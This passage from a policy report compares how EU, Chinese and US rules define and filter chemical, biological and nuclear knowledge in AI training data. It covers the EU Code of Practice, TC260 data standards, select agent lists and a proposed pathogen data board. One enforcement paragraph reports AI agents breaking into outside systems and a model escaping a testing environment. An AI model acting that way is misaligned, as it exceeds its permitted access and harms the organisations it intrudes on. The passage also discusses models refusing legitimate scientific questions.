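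The duties attached to the list changed more. The chairs removed the key performance indicators that earlier drafts included for measuring compliance, and wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final text, mostly because the drafters merged some into others. Outside evaluation, a separate commitment in the third draft, is now in an appendix, where it is still binding. Whistleblower protection had also been a separate commitment, but it was weakened more, and most of what remains is an example of a healthy attitude to risk.

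The chairs held workshops specifically for model providers, giving them a channel that other participants lacked. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that this favoured large technology companies. They wrote that civil society groups had far less opportunity to discuss the text with its authors.

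The chairs openly listed the workshops among the main features of the process, together with meetings with member states and the Parliament, a public consultation that drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts that drew 354 and 336 responses. The European Commission likewise attributed the improvements in the third draft to feedback on the second. Many people could comment, but it is unclear from these figures whose comments changed the text. A company that can question a drafter for an hour has more opportunity to influence the draft than a charity that fills in a survey.

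Most of the companies' public complaints concerned matters other than CBRN. In early 2025, Google and Meta objected to demands on copyright and outside testing. The objection that bears most directly on weapons came from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Its *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* opposed the fixed list of risks, as the company had when the first draft appeared, and argued that the list would shut smaller developers and researchers out of building the technology. The company thought developers should concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead, and it considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four risks.

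The drafters kept the list anyway, and they kept outside testing, with exceptions, so there is little sign that companies got their way on the category itself. Companies may have had more influence on the acceptance criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing frameworks with their own capability thresholds since 2023, and the Code now requires such frameworks for compliance and lets developers set the thresholds. The drafters may have deferred to the companies, or they may have had no tested alternative, since no public body had a CBRN threshold to offer. Minutes of the provider workshops would help show which explanation is right.

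### Who signed

The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral as signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter in 2025. It therefore accepted the CBRN commitments, but must satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright rules in some other way. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

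Although Meta refused to sign the Code, Article 55 still requires it to assess systemic risks and persuade the Commission that its method is adequate. Recital 110 makes it hard to argue that this assessment can leave out CBRN. Meta did avoid the Code's prescribed steps, such as setting measurable tiers for each specified risk and using outside evaluators for each new model. But it may face closer scrutiny, because the Commission warned in its guidelines that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information.

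The AI Office, as regulator, also chairs a continuing taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code. Developers could use it to agree on how to interpret "significantly", which would make their assessments easier to compare. That interpretation would have official backing, and the companies that must follow it would have helped to write it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model. It can also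 fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted few large fines in the first year, with corrective orders outnumbering them. He said an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine. Such an order might matter a good deal for CBRN because it could require a developer to tighten its safeguards before resuming sales.

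The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The AI Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

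In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. She did not mention chemical or biological knowledge, but the answers could still be relevant to it, since an outside evaluator with poor access can't judge a company's biological tests. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then impose a fine.

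The Commission was reacting to a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July and to Anthropic's later disclosure that three of its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. By 14 October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that the risks were at present mainly in cybersecurity, but that a more serious danger, the use of powerful models to develop biological weapons, might come later.

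That order of priorities is understandable after real break-ins, but it postpones defining what counts as hazardous biology. The European Commission has started to explain other vague parts of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk and ends with a detailed checklist. A similar document on CBRN would have to explain what makes a lowered barrier significant.

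### The office has hired others to write the thresholds

The AI Office has commissioned work that might produce such an explanation. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help with enforcement, in a tender worth €9.08 million according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. The first of the tender's six parts concerned CBRN.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won that part. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the three-year contract. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on measuring AI risk. Three subcontractors will supply expertise in CBRN threats, threat modelling and test engineering.

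The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. Under the Code's procedure, each developer writes these for itself. The contractors will also build tests, attack models to see whether safeguards hold, and brief the Commission on new developments. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, includes on-demand studies of uplift and a standard template for reporting the results.

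SecureBio (2026) will contribute the Virology Capabilities Test, an existing set of questions on laboratory work with viruses, and write new tests for biological threats that existing tests miss. It will also measure how human experts perform, so that the office can compare models with them. A threshold could then be a score on a named test, which is far more definite than the word "significantly".

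Much of this expertise comes from a small group of organisations and people. SecureBio helped to write WMDP, the benchmark behind the *Deep Ignorance* filter. It also tested GPT-6 Astra's refusals and already had a contract from CAISI for biological tests. GovAI, one of the subcontractors, is a research centre where Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the Code's drafting, has worked. The Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code, is developing tests for wider social risks under another part of the tender. None of this shows that AI developers influenced the work, but if these specialists overlook the same dangerous biology, the American and European tests may both miss it.

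The AI Office does not yet appear to have published a CBRN threshold, scenario or test, though it may already use drafts internally. Publicly, the European Union has a general category and a compulsory procedure for assessing it, but developers still set the working definitions. The contract to make the category more precise runs until about the start of 2029.

A finished threshold would establish when a model is too capable to sell without stronger safeguards, and the Commission could enforce it by ordering a developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Developers would still have to decide which papers to delete from the training data and which questions to refuse. A company whose model exceeded the threshold could meet an order to reduce the risk with a stricter conversation filter and keep its own list of forbidden subjects.

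The tender notice specifies that the new tests will be private to the Commission, so outsiders may never see them. Independent virologists could not check them, just as they cannot check AISI's. But a developer that disagrees with the result can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

Help Net Security reports that the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Insiders can report a developer anonymously, and companies that build products on its model can file a complaint. A microbiologist whose questions a chatbot keeps refusing can use neither channel unless she works for the developer or one of those companies.

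## China's standards bodies address the training data directly

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has advised developers since 2024 to exclude weapons data from training, whereas the EU's Code lets them keep every virology paper in their training data if their other safeguards are good enough. TC260 also prepared a national standard under which companies test their training data against a list of unwanted content and reject any source that contains too much of it. The list begins with political content and has no entry for weapons knowledge.

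### Advice to leave weapons data out

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists AI risks and measures against each. One risk is that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. President Biden's 2023 executive order described the danger in nearly the same words, though the Chinese version adds missiles and omits radiological weapons.

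In one sentence, TC260 advises developers to select their training data strictly, to exclude "sensitive data in high-risk fields" such as these weapons and missiles. It does not define "sensitive" or give examples, so an engineer following this advice would have to write the working definition. The framework's separate guidelines for developers cover bias, privacy and copyright but do not repeat the point about weapons.

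By "sensitive data", TC260 may have meant confidential records from weapons programmes, which a developer could exclude without removing public science such as textbooks. A table at the end of the framework, which matches each risk with its countermeasures, supports this reading. It lists the exclusion of weapons data under improper training content and data leaks, rather than under the misuse of dual-use technology. The countermeasures for that misuse are to limit what AI services can do and to trace what customers use them for.

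Version 2.0, which TC260 released on 15 September 2025, deals with public knowledge more openly. According to passages quoted by China Daily (2025), developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Extremists or terrorists could use such a model to learn how to make and use these weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

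As quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, the proposed remedy is still to exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields. This does not specify where basic knowledge ends and sensitive knowledge begins. Version 2.0 also warns about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Filtering the training data does little to stop a model from using sensitive information it retrieves this way, which was also a weakness of the *Deep Ignorance* filter.

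Version 1.0 is not binding. DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes it as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. Version 2.0 keeps the same overall structure. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes version 2.0's detailed technical guidance as recommendations. The guidance could still become more formal, because version 2.0 sorts AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, and SESEC expects new national and sector standards to build on this grading.

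### A standard with a list of 29 risks

In April 2025, China's market regulator (SAMR) and its standards administration (SAC) issued a more exact document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect that November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard. It grew out of a 2024 technical document from TC260 with the same title, numbered TC260-003.

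These texts matter more to a company than the framework does because they are tied to China's 2023 rules for public chatbots and similar services. Article 17 of those rules calls for a security assessment, and according to SESEC, TC260-003 set a clear standard for it. Companies must also file certain services with the authorities, and TC260-003 calls for an assessment report with the filing. The 2025 standard supports the same filing process, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

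Under TC260-003, a company that missed a requirement did not automatically fail if it could report the gap, give its reasons and describe a plan to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in its translation of the 2025 standard that fierce competition and the rapid release of new models make it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

Both documents have an annex that lists the main risks in training data and in a model's answers. Four groups, with 29 risks in all, apply to the choice of data:

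| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy |

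Another two risks concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in demanding uses such as medical information.

None of the 29 is about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. TC260-003 mentioned biological and chemical weapons once, in an instruction to companies to focus on risks such as the use of AI to create them. The instruction was in the general provisions in Chapter 4, and the assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so companies did not have to report on it. It is missing from the requirements and the list of risks in the 2025 standard.

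### How a data source passes or fails

A "source" can be a web domain, a data supplier or a public dataset. Before collecting from a source, a company must check a random sample of its content. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means any of the 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source. It checks again after collection, and may not use the data for training if more than 5% contains such information.

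Suppose a company wants text from a discussion site and draws 1,000 pages at random. Reviewers find that 20 pages contain regional insults, 16 reproduce pirated novels and 15 criticise the government in a way that they classify as harming the national image. No page has more than one of these problems, so 51 pages, or 5.1%, contain a listed risk. This is above the 5% limit, so the company must reject the whole site. If the reviewers had found one fewer page of political criticism, the share would have been exactly 5% and the site would have passed.

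The standard does not set a size for this sample, and the size affects the result. Suppose 6% of a site's pages contain a listed risk, so the site should fail. A company that checks 100 pages has about a 44% chance of finding five or fewer such pages and accepting the site. If it checks 4,000 pages, the chance of wrongly accepting the site is below 1%.

Passing the source check does not make the flagged pages acceptable for training. The company must filter all its training data to remove them, using keywords, classifiers or manual checks. The standard's assessment methods then test what remains in two ways:

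- **By hand.** People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. In a sample of 4,000, 160 bad items would pass and 161 would fail.
- **By software.** Keyword searches or classifiers examine at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be clean. For a collection of one million documents, this means testing 100,000 and finding no more than 2,000 bad ones.

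These limits are stricter than the one for sources. If 4.5% of the pages in every source were bad, each source would probably pass, but a sample of 4,000 unfiltered pages would contain about 180 bad ones and fail. TC260-003 used the same percentages for the training data as a whole. The 2025 version applies them separately to each type of data, such as text or images, which stops a company from offsetting bad images with clean text. It also moves the sampling rules into an annex of reference methods and labels the list of risks "for reference", whereas TC260 had called its list normative.

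Suppose the company also wants an archive of 1,000 virology papers, of which 300 describe ways to alter viruses. If the papers don't infringe copyright or contain anything else on the list, the archive scores 0% and passes. A strict reviewer might count instructions for a weapon as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but a paper written to improve a vaccine fits neither description, even if it contains the knowledge that worries biosecurity specialists.

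SAMR and SAC's companion standard on training data, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025, 2025), uses the same 29 risks and the same limits of 5%, 96% and 98%. It also has no category for weapons. It requires companies to protect industry data according to the rules of the industry concerned, which might bring in separate controls on fields such as pathogen research, but it does not name any.

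A Chinese developer could therefore document the removal of pirated novels and political criticism in its assessment report without mentioning nerve agents. Compliance with these standards gives no indication of whether the developer filters CBRN material or how its models respond to dangerous questions.

### What the company still decides

TC260 helped produce both the framework and the 2025 standard, and both direct developers to remove material before training. The framework names chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but provides no way to check whether a developer has removed the data. The standard includes such a check but applies it to other subjects.

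The standard sets the risk categories and percentage limits, but company staff decide much of what counts in practice, such as whether a particular page harms the national image. Under the reference methods, the company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the political group, and updates it weekly. It also builds classifiers that cover every risk on the list. Under TC260-003, the company could also carry out the assessment itself, as long as its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and its legal side signed the report.

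DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the 2025 standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies may have influenced the sampling methods, which determine how much the checks cost. They probably had less influence on the political entries, because the idea of illegal and unhealthy information in TC260-003 came from existing rules for online content.

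### From weapons to politics

The Chinese standard is a concrete example of a common worry about letting governments define hazardous knowledge. Once a state can require developers to remove one subject from training data, it has the tools to remove others. Developers already have the classifiers, inspectors know what records to ask for, and a new subject needs only a new heading and some examples. An official could use the process for suppressing nerve agent instructions to suppress reports of a famine.

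Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the framework puts threats to "ideological security" in the same catalogue as biological weapons. CSET noted that the draft of the companion standard counted censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety, along with protecting people from physical harm.

Some entries on the list can also grow without anyone revising the standard. The political group ends with "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so any new ban on content becomes a reason to reject data. TC260-003 went further and barred companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies.

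Removing documents from training data is also harder to notice than a refusal. If the developer has deleted the best accounts of a protest, the chatbot may give a thin or one-sided answer that the user assumes is complete. But *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work mainly on precise facts. If so, it might hide a little-known event but have more trouble removing a widespread opinion.

China's rules for online content already covered political speech when TC260 extended them to training data in 2024. The list that companies test against still does not include weapons knowledge. China's example therefore does not show a list of weapons hazards growing into political censorship. In a country with strong protection for political speech, courts might stop censorship from spreading to training data in this way, and a weapons agency would have less reason to try to extend it.

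### What could keep a list narrow

Supporters of public definitions can reply that a narrow mandate limits the danger. A legislature could allow an agency to list only knowledge that helps people make weapons capable of mass casualties, and require a new law before the agency adds another subject. The American NNSA already works under a similar limit in practice, because its expertise and legal duties concern nuclear weapons. It would struggle to justify an indicator for criticism of the president. A general cybersecurity committee responsible for everything from viruses to the national image has no such limit.

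Published criteria also let outsiders notice when a list grows, to some extent even in China. Because the standards are public, CSET's translation of TC260-003 could separate the risks that other countries recognise, such as copyright infringement, from those specific to China's censored internet. Publication helps when courts, legislators or a free press can act on what they read, but it did not keep political content off China's list. The Chinese text gives far more public detail about its categories and limits than the NNSA gives about its nuclear indicators, yet it lists political content first.

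An agency could keep the detailed entries of a weapons list secret and still publish the list's headings, the number of documents removed under each, and the procedure for adding a new heading. Reviewers with security clearances, like the lawyers in the *Progressive* case, could then check that the secret entries belong under those headings.

Besides requiring companies to test whether a model refused what it should, TC260-003 limited how often it could refuse questions it should answer. That limit would be worth copying for this purpose. Companies had to keep at least 500 such questions, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of a random sample of at least 300. A public body that restricted biological knowledge could set a similar limit for ordinary questions from doctors and vaccine researchers, to check whether models were also refusing legitimate scientific questions. The Chinese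 standard requires questions on subjects such as China's political system, culture and history, but none on virology or chemistry, so a model that refused every question in those two fields could still pass.

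## Biology: from lists of pathogens to a proposed public board for training data

China's standards explain in detail how to test training data, but they don't include weapons among the things to test for. Western governments have listed dangerous pathogens for decades, although they wrote their lists to control storage, exports and research grants. AI researchers borrow these lists because they are official and ready to use. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, drew on two of them to identify their "pathogens of concern".

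### The select agent list

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for the way he had placed the order. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and regulate their transfer. In 2002, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people, Congress extended the controls to possession and use. It also gave the Agriculture Department its own list for diseases of animals and plants.

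The two departments now list about 60 "select agents", including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the toxin ricin. When deciding what to list, the health department must by law consider how badly exposure harms people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, whether effective drugs and vaccines exist, and the needs of vulnerable groups such as children. The agriculture department applies similar criteria to animals, plants and farm products. The law doesn't specify how to weigh these criteria, so officials and their scientific advisers must use judgment.

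A laboratory must register before it works with a select agent, keep the agent secure and let the FBI check its staff. Possessing one without registering is a crime. These strict rules slow research, so scientists argue over what belongs on the list. Researchers who study brucellosis, a disease that mainly affects livestock, complained for years that listing *Brucella* bacteria held back vaccine research. The departments must review the list at least every two years, and they removed the three listed species of *Brucella* in a revision that took effect in January 2025.

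The health department never listed the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic, although its list includes the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Guarding laboratory samples achieves little once a virus is circulating everywhere. In 2021 the department did list hybrids made by deliberately giving the pandemic virus harmful traits from the older one. Danger is only one of the things officials consider when deciding which samples are worth securing.

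A DNA sequence stored on a computer is not a select agent, though a physical copy is one if it could produce an infectious form of a listed virus. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether officials could define select agents by their sequences instead of their names. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone how dangerous an organism would be, and that this would not change soon.

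### The Australia Group's export lists

In the 1980s Iraq made chemical weapons partly with materials bought from Western companies. Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their controls, and the resulting Australia Group first met in 1985. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, agree by consensus on common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment such as fermenters. Because the lists are not a treaty, each member writes them into its own law and decides whether to license each export.

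A company usually needs a licence to send a listed virus abroad and may need one to send technical information about producing the virus. The Australia Group's guidelines exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Language models learn mostly from public text, so a restriction on training data would have to cover information that these controls exempt.

### Rules for risky experiments

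A different set of American rules covers dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate experiments whose results someone could directly misuse. In 2011, two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and scientists argued over whether journals should publish the details. The government's first policy, in 2012, covered 15 pathogens and toxins and applied only to experiments that could have one of seven effects, such as making a disease more contagious. A revision in May 2024 covered many more pathogens and added stricter review of work that might create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

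That revision was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. The order also called for a new policy within 120 days, and the White House approved one in July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that risks any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it escape immunity or treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a change from basing rules on a limited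 list of pathogens to basing them on the possible consequences of research.

Researchers first judge whether their project meets the definition. If it might, they assess the risks with a committee at their institution, and an independent federal body then advises the funding agency. That body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work carries no such risk. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has paused research it has identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function work, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

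The policy places few restrictions on AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

### What the lists leave an AI developer to decide

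A developer needs to know what a reader could do with a text, but the name of an organism identifies only the text's subject. A filter that removed every document naming a select agent would delete a history of smallpox eradication, a farmer's guide to foot-and-mouth disease and news reports about the anthrax letters. It would keep a protocol for a laboratory technique that works on many viruses if the author had demonstrated the technique on a harmless one.

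Pathogen names work better for databases of biological sequences, where each entry usually records the organism it came from. They can also be one label among several, as BioTIER's select agent tags are. Neither use distinguishes a vaccine researcher's question about a listed virus from an attacker's.

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy come closer to a usable test for training data, since a reviewer could ask whether a document explains how to make a virus more transmissible. But the policy's reviewers judge a proposed experiment and know its investigator, institution and purpose, while someone filtering training data has only a paragraph from the web. That paragraph might also help a public health agency recognise a dangerous new variant, and the developer has to make a single decision about it for all future users of the model.

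### Five levels of pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying the data itself. Doni Bloomfield is a law professor at Fordham University, and his co-authors include Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Their main concern is specialised models that learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. Pannu told Axios that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

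The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so BDL-3 data need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

| Level | Data it covers, in general terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with activity logs and limits on downloads |
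| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals | Accredited users, with hardware security keys |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses with human pandemic potential more dangerous than their known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring inside such an environment |

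Two files about the same virus can therefore have different levels, which is not possible with a list of organisms. The virus's genome alone would be at BDL-1, while measurements linking changes in the genome to immune evasion could be at BDL-3 or BDL-4.

The levels also differ from the select agent list in which organisms they cover. All four restricted levels concern viruses, so data about the anthrax bacterium would be at BDL-0, open to everyone, although American law puts anthrax among the select agents that need the tightest security. Data on the COVID-19 virus could be at the highest level, although the virus itself is not a select agent. The coverage differs because the select agent rules are meant to stop attacks with existing pathogens, while Bloomfield and his co-authors want to keep AI from helping to design viruses that could start a pandemic.

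At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work in what health researchers call a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and take away only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY in England already lets researchers study patient records in this way. Scientists could train models inside the environment, but should not be able to export the raw weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data, because the exported model might retain the dangerous ability.

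Some of the proposed safeguards are not ready. The paper proposes hiding marks in datasets so that officials can trace a leak, but acknowledges that they are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. Recognising users by how they type would take months of tracking each person. Durably hiding sensitive data from the people who compute with it "may be very difficult or impossible", according to the paper. Health research environments also do not yet host very large AI training runs, which need far more computing power than a statistical study.

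Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reported a warning from more than 100 researchers that some public biological data could help people design dangerous viruses. According to the BDL paper, a group of that size endorsed data controls in general at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. The five levels are the paper's own proposal for how such controls might work, and it describes them as hypotheses to test.

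### Does withholding the data withhold the ability?

The scheme depends on the assumption that a model becomes good at what its data describes. The authors assume, for example, that a model needs sequences from human viruses to write realistic ones. They also assume that measurements of how viruses behave are more dangerous than plain sequences, because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genome. The committee that rejected sequence-based select agents in 2010 reasoned similarly.

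The first evidence came from developers who had voluntarily left out viral data. EvolutionaryScale trained the open version of ESM3, its protein-design model, without a large set of viral proteins. This made the open model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse on other proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but not viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 then performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

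No public body asked for either exclusion or decided where the boundary should lie. Most developers of such models exclude nothing. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in 1.4% of biological models other than language models, compared with 95% of leading language models. Developers also don't seem to keep the riskiest tools closed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an assessment of 57 advanced biological tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The assessors found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility.

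Some of the researchers behind BDL later trained Evo 2 further on human viruses that its developers had excluded. The model improved at predicting other human viruses and became somewhat better at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues call the latter ability modest, and conclude that filtering alone cannot prevent harmful retraining. This weakens the case for releasing a model and relying on the filtering to keep it safe, which developers have sometimes done, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). But the researchers needed the missing sequences to restore the ability, which strengthens the case for controlling the data.

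The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues is a cleaner test because they trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. When they removed only some families of virus from a mid-sized model's training data, the model performed worse mostly on those families and did not readily make up for the loss with what it had learned from other viruses. The researchers call this encouraging for data controls and cite the BDL proposal. Two of them, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also co-wrote that proposal, so their support is not fully independent.

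Other results fit the assumption less well. In the same study, the filtered model regained some of its ability to predict viral mutations after further training on measurements of non-viral proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that models trained on filtered data may already contain signs of dual-use knowledge.

Several existing models predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. The BDL proposal warns that its framework will need revision if a model can learn enough from large amounts of less sensitive data. A developer could then build the ability from BDL-0 and BDL-1 data, and the strict controls on BDL-4 would inconvenience researchers without preventing much.

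Experiments so far have mostly left sequences out of training data. They support treating viral sequences differently from other biological data, but do not show that BDL-4 data is more dangerous than BDL-2 data. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without each type of measurement, as the authors recommend. Researchers would have to run these tests securely, because a positive result would mean they had trained a dangerous model.

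### The proposed Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into rules. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They would decide which virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data belong at each level, and review the rules regularly as models improve.

Four principles, which the authors draw from the history of research oversight, would guide the system:

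1. **Clear rules.** Scientists should be able to classify their data without much subjective judgment, so that similar cases get similar treatment.
2. **A neutral arbiter.** The enforcer should be neither hostile to scientists nor one of their funders.
3. **Deadlines and appeals.** Scientists should get decisions by a guaranteed date and be able to appeal to an independent body.
4. **Universal coverage.** The rules should bind privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants.

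Suppose a university team plans to measure how thousands of mutations affect the way antibodies bind to a flu virus. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would classify the project, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. If the team thought the committee's level was too strict, it could appeal. Once the data existed, other scientists would apply for access under the rules for its level.

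The first principle responds to earlier American policies that asked scientists what they could "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment. The paper calls that standard too vague for people who may lack the relevant expertise. Yet it defines each of its own four restricted levels as data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn certain things. The levels classify hazards, but the board would have to write the working definition by replacing that phrase with specific viruses, measurements and quantities.

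The July 2026 policy falls short of these principles. It creates a single review body and sets a target of 90 days for its recommendations. But the funding agencies establish the body, the funding ban does not cover privately financed research, and scientists must judge for themselves what would have "significant negative societal consequences".

*Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* proposes that NIH issue interim rules if Congress moves too slowly. NIH could make them a condition of its grants, as it did with early rules on genetic engineering and research on human subjects. An agency can change grant conditions without a new law, and according to the paper's interview notes, American researchers produce most of the data that would fall into the upper levels. The paper presents this only as a stopgap, because NIH would be regulating scientists it funds and could not regulate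 anyone else.

The board would have no authority over existing data, so viral genomes in public databases and measurements already published would stay available. The proposal covers datasets, not the articles, textbooks and web pages from which chatbots learn. The board would therefore not rule on whether a company should filter a virology paper out of a language model's training data, though the company might borrow the board's categories, as researchers now borrow the select agent list.

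Leaving existing data alone avoids a futile attempt to recall files already copied around the world, but it also limits the board's benefit, because the sequences that restored abilities to Evo 2 and the protein models were already public. The board could matter more for future measurements, which laboratories are producing faster and in formats better suited to AI. The usefulness of these new measurements to an attacker would depend on how much they add to the data already public, which nobody has measured.

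### The case for leaving data open

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, argues against removing data from training because risky data is too hard to define. Researchers struggle to work out which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction, so they cannot know in advance which data points to remove so that a model fails to predict greater virulence but still predicts that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. Developers' main remaining option would be to exclude large amounts of data, which the report calls impractical and more likely to hinder research.

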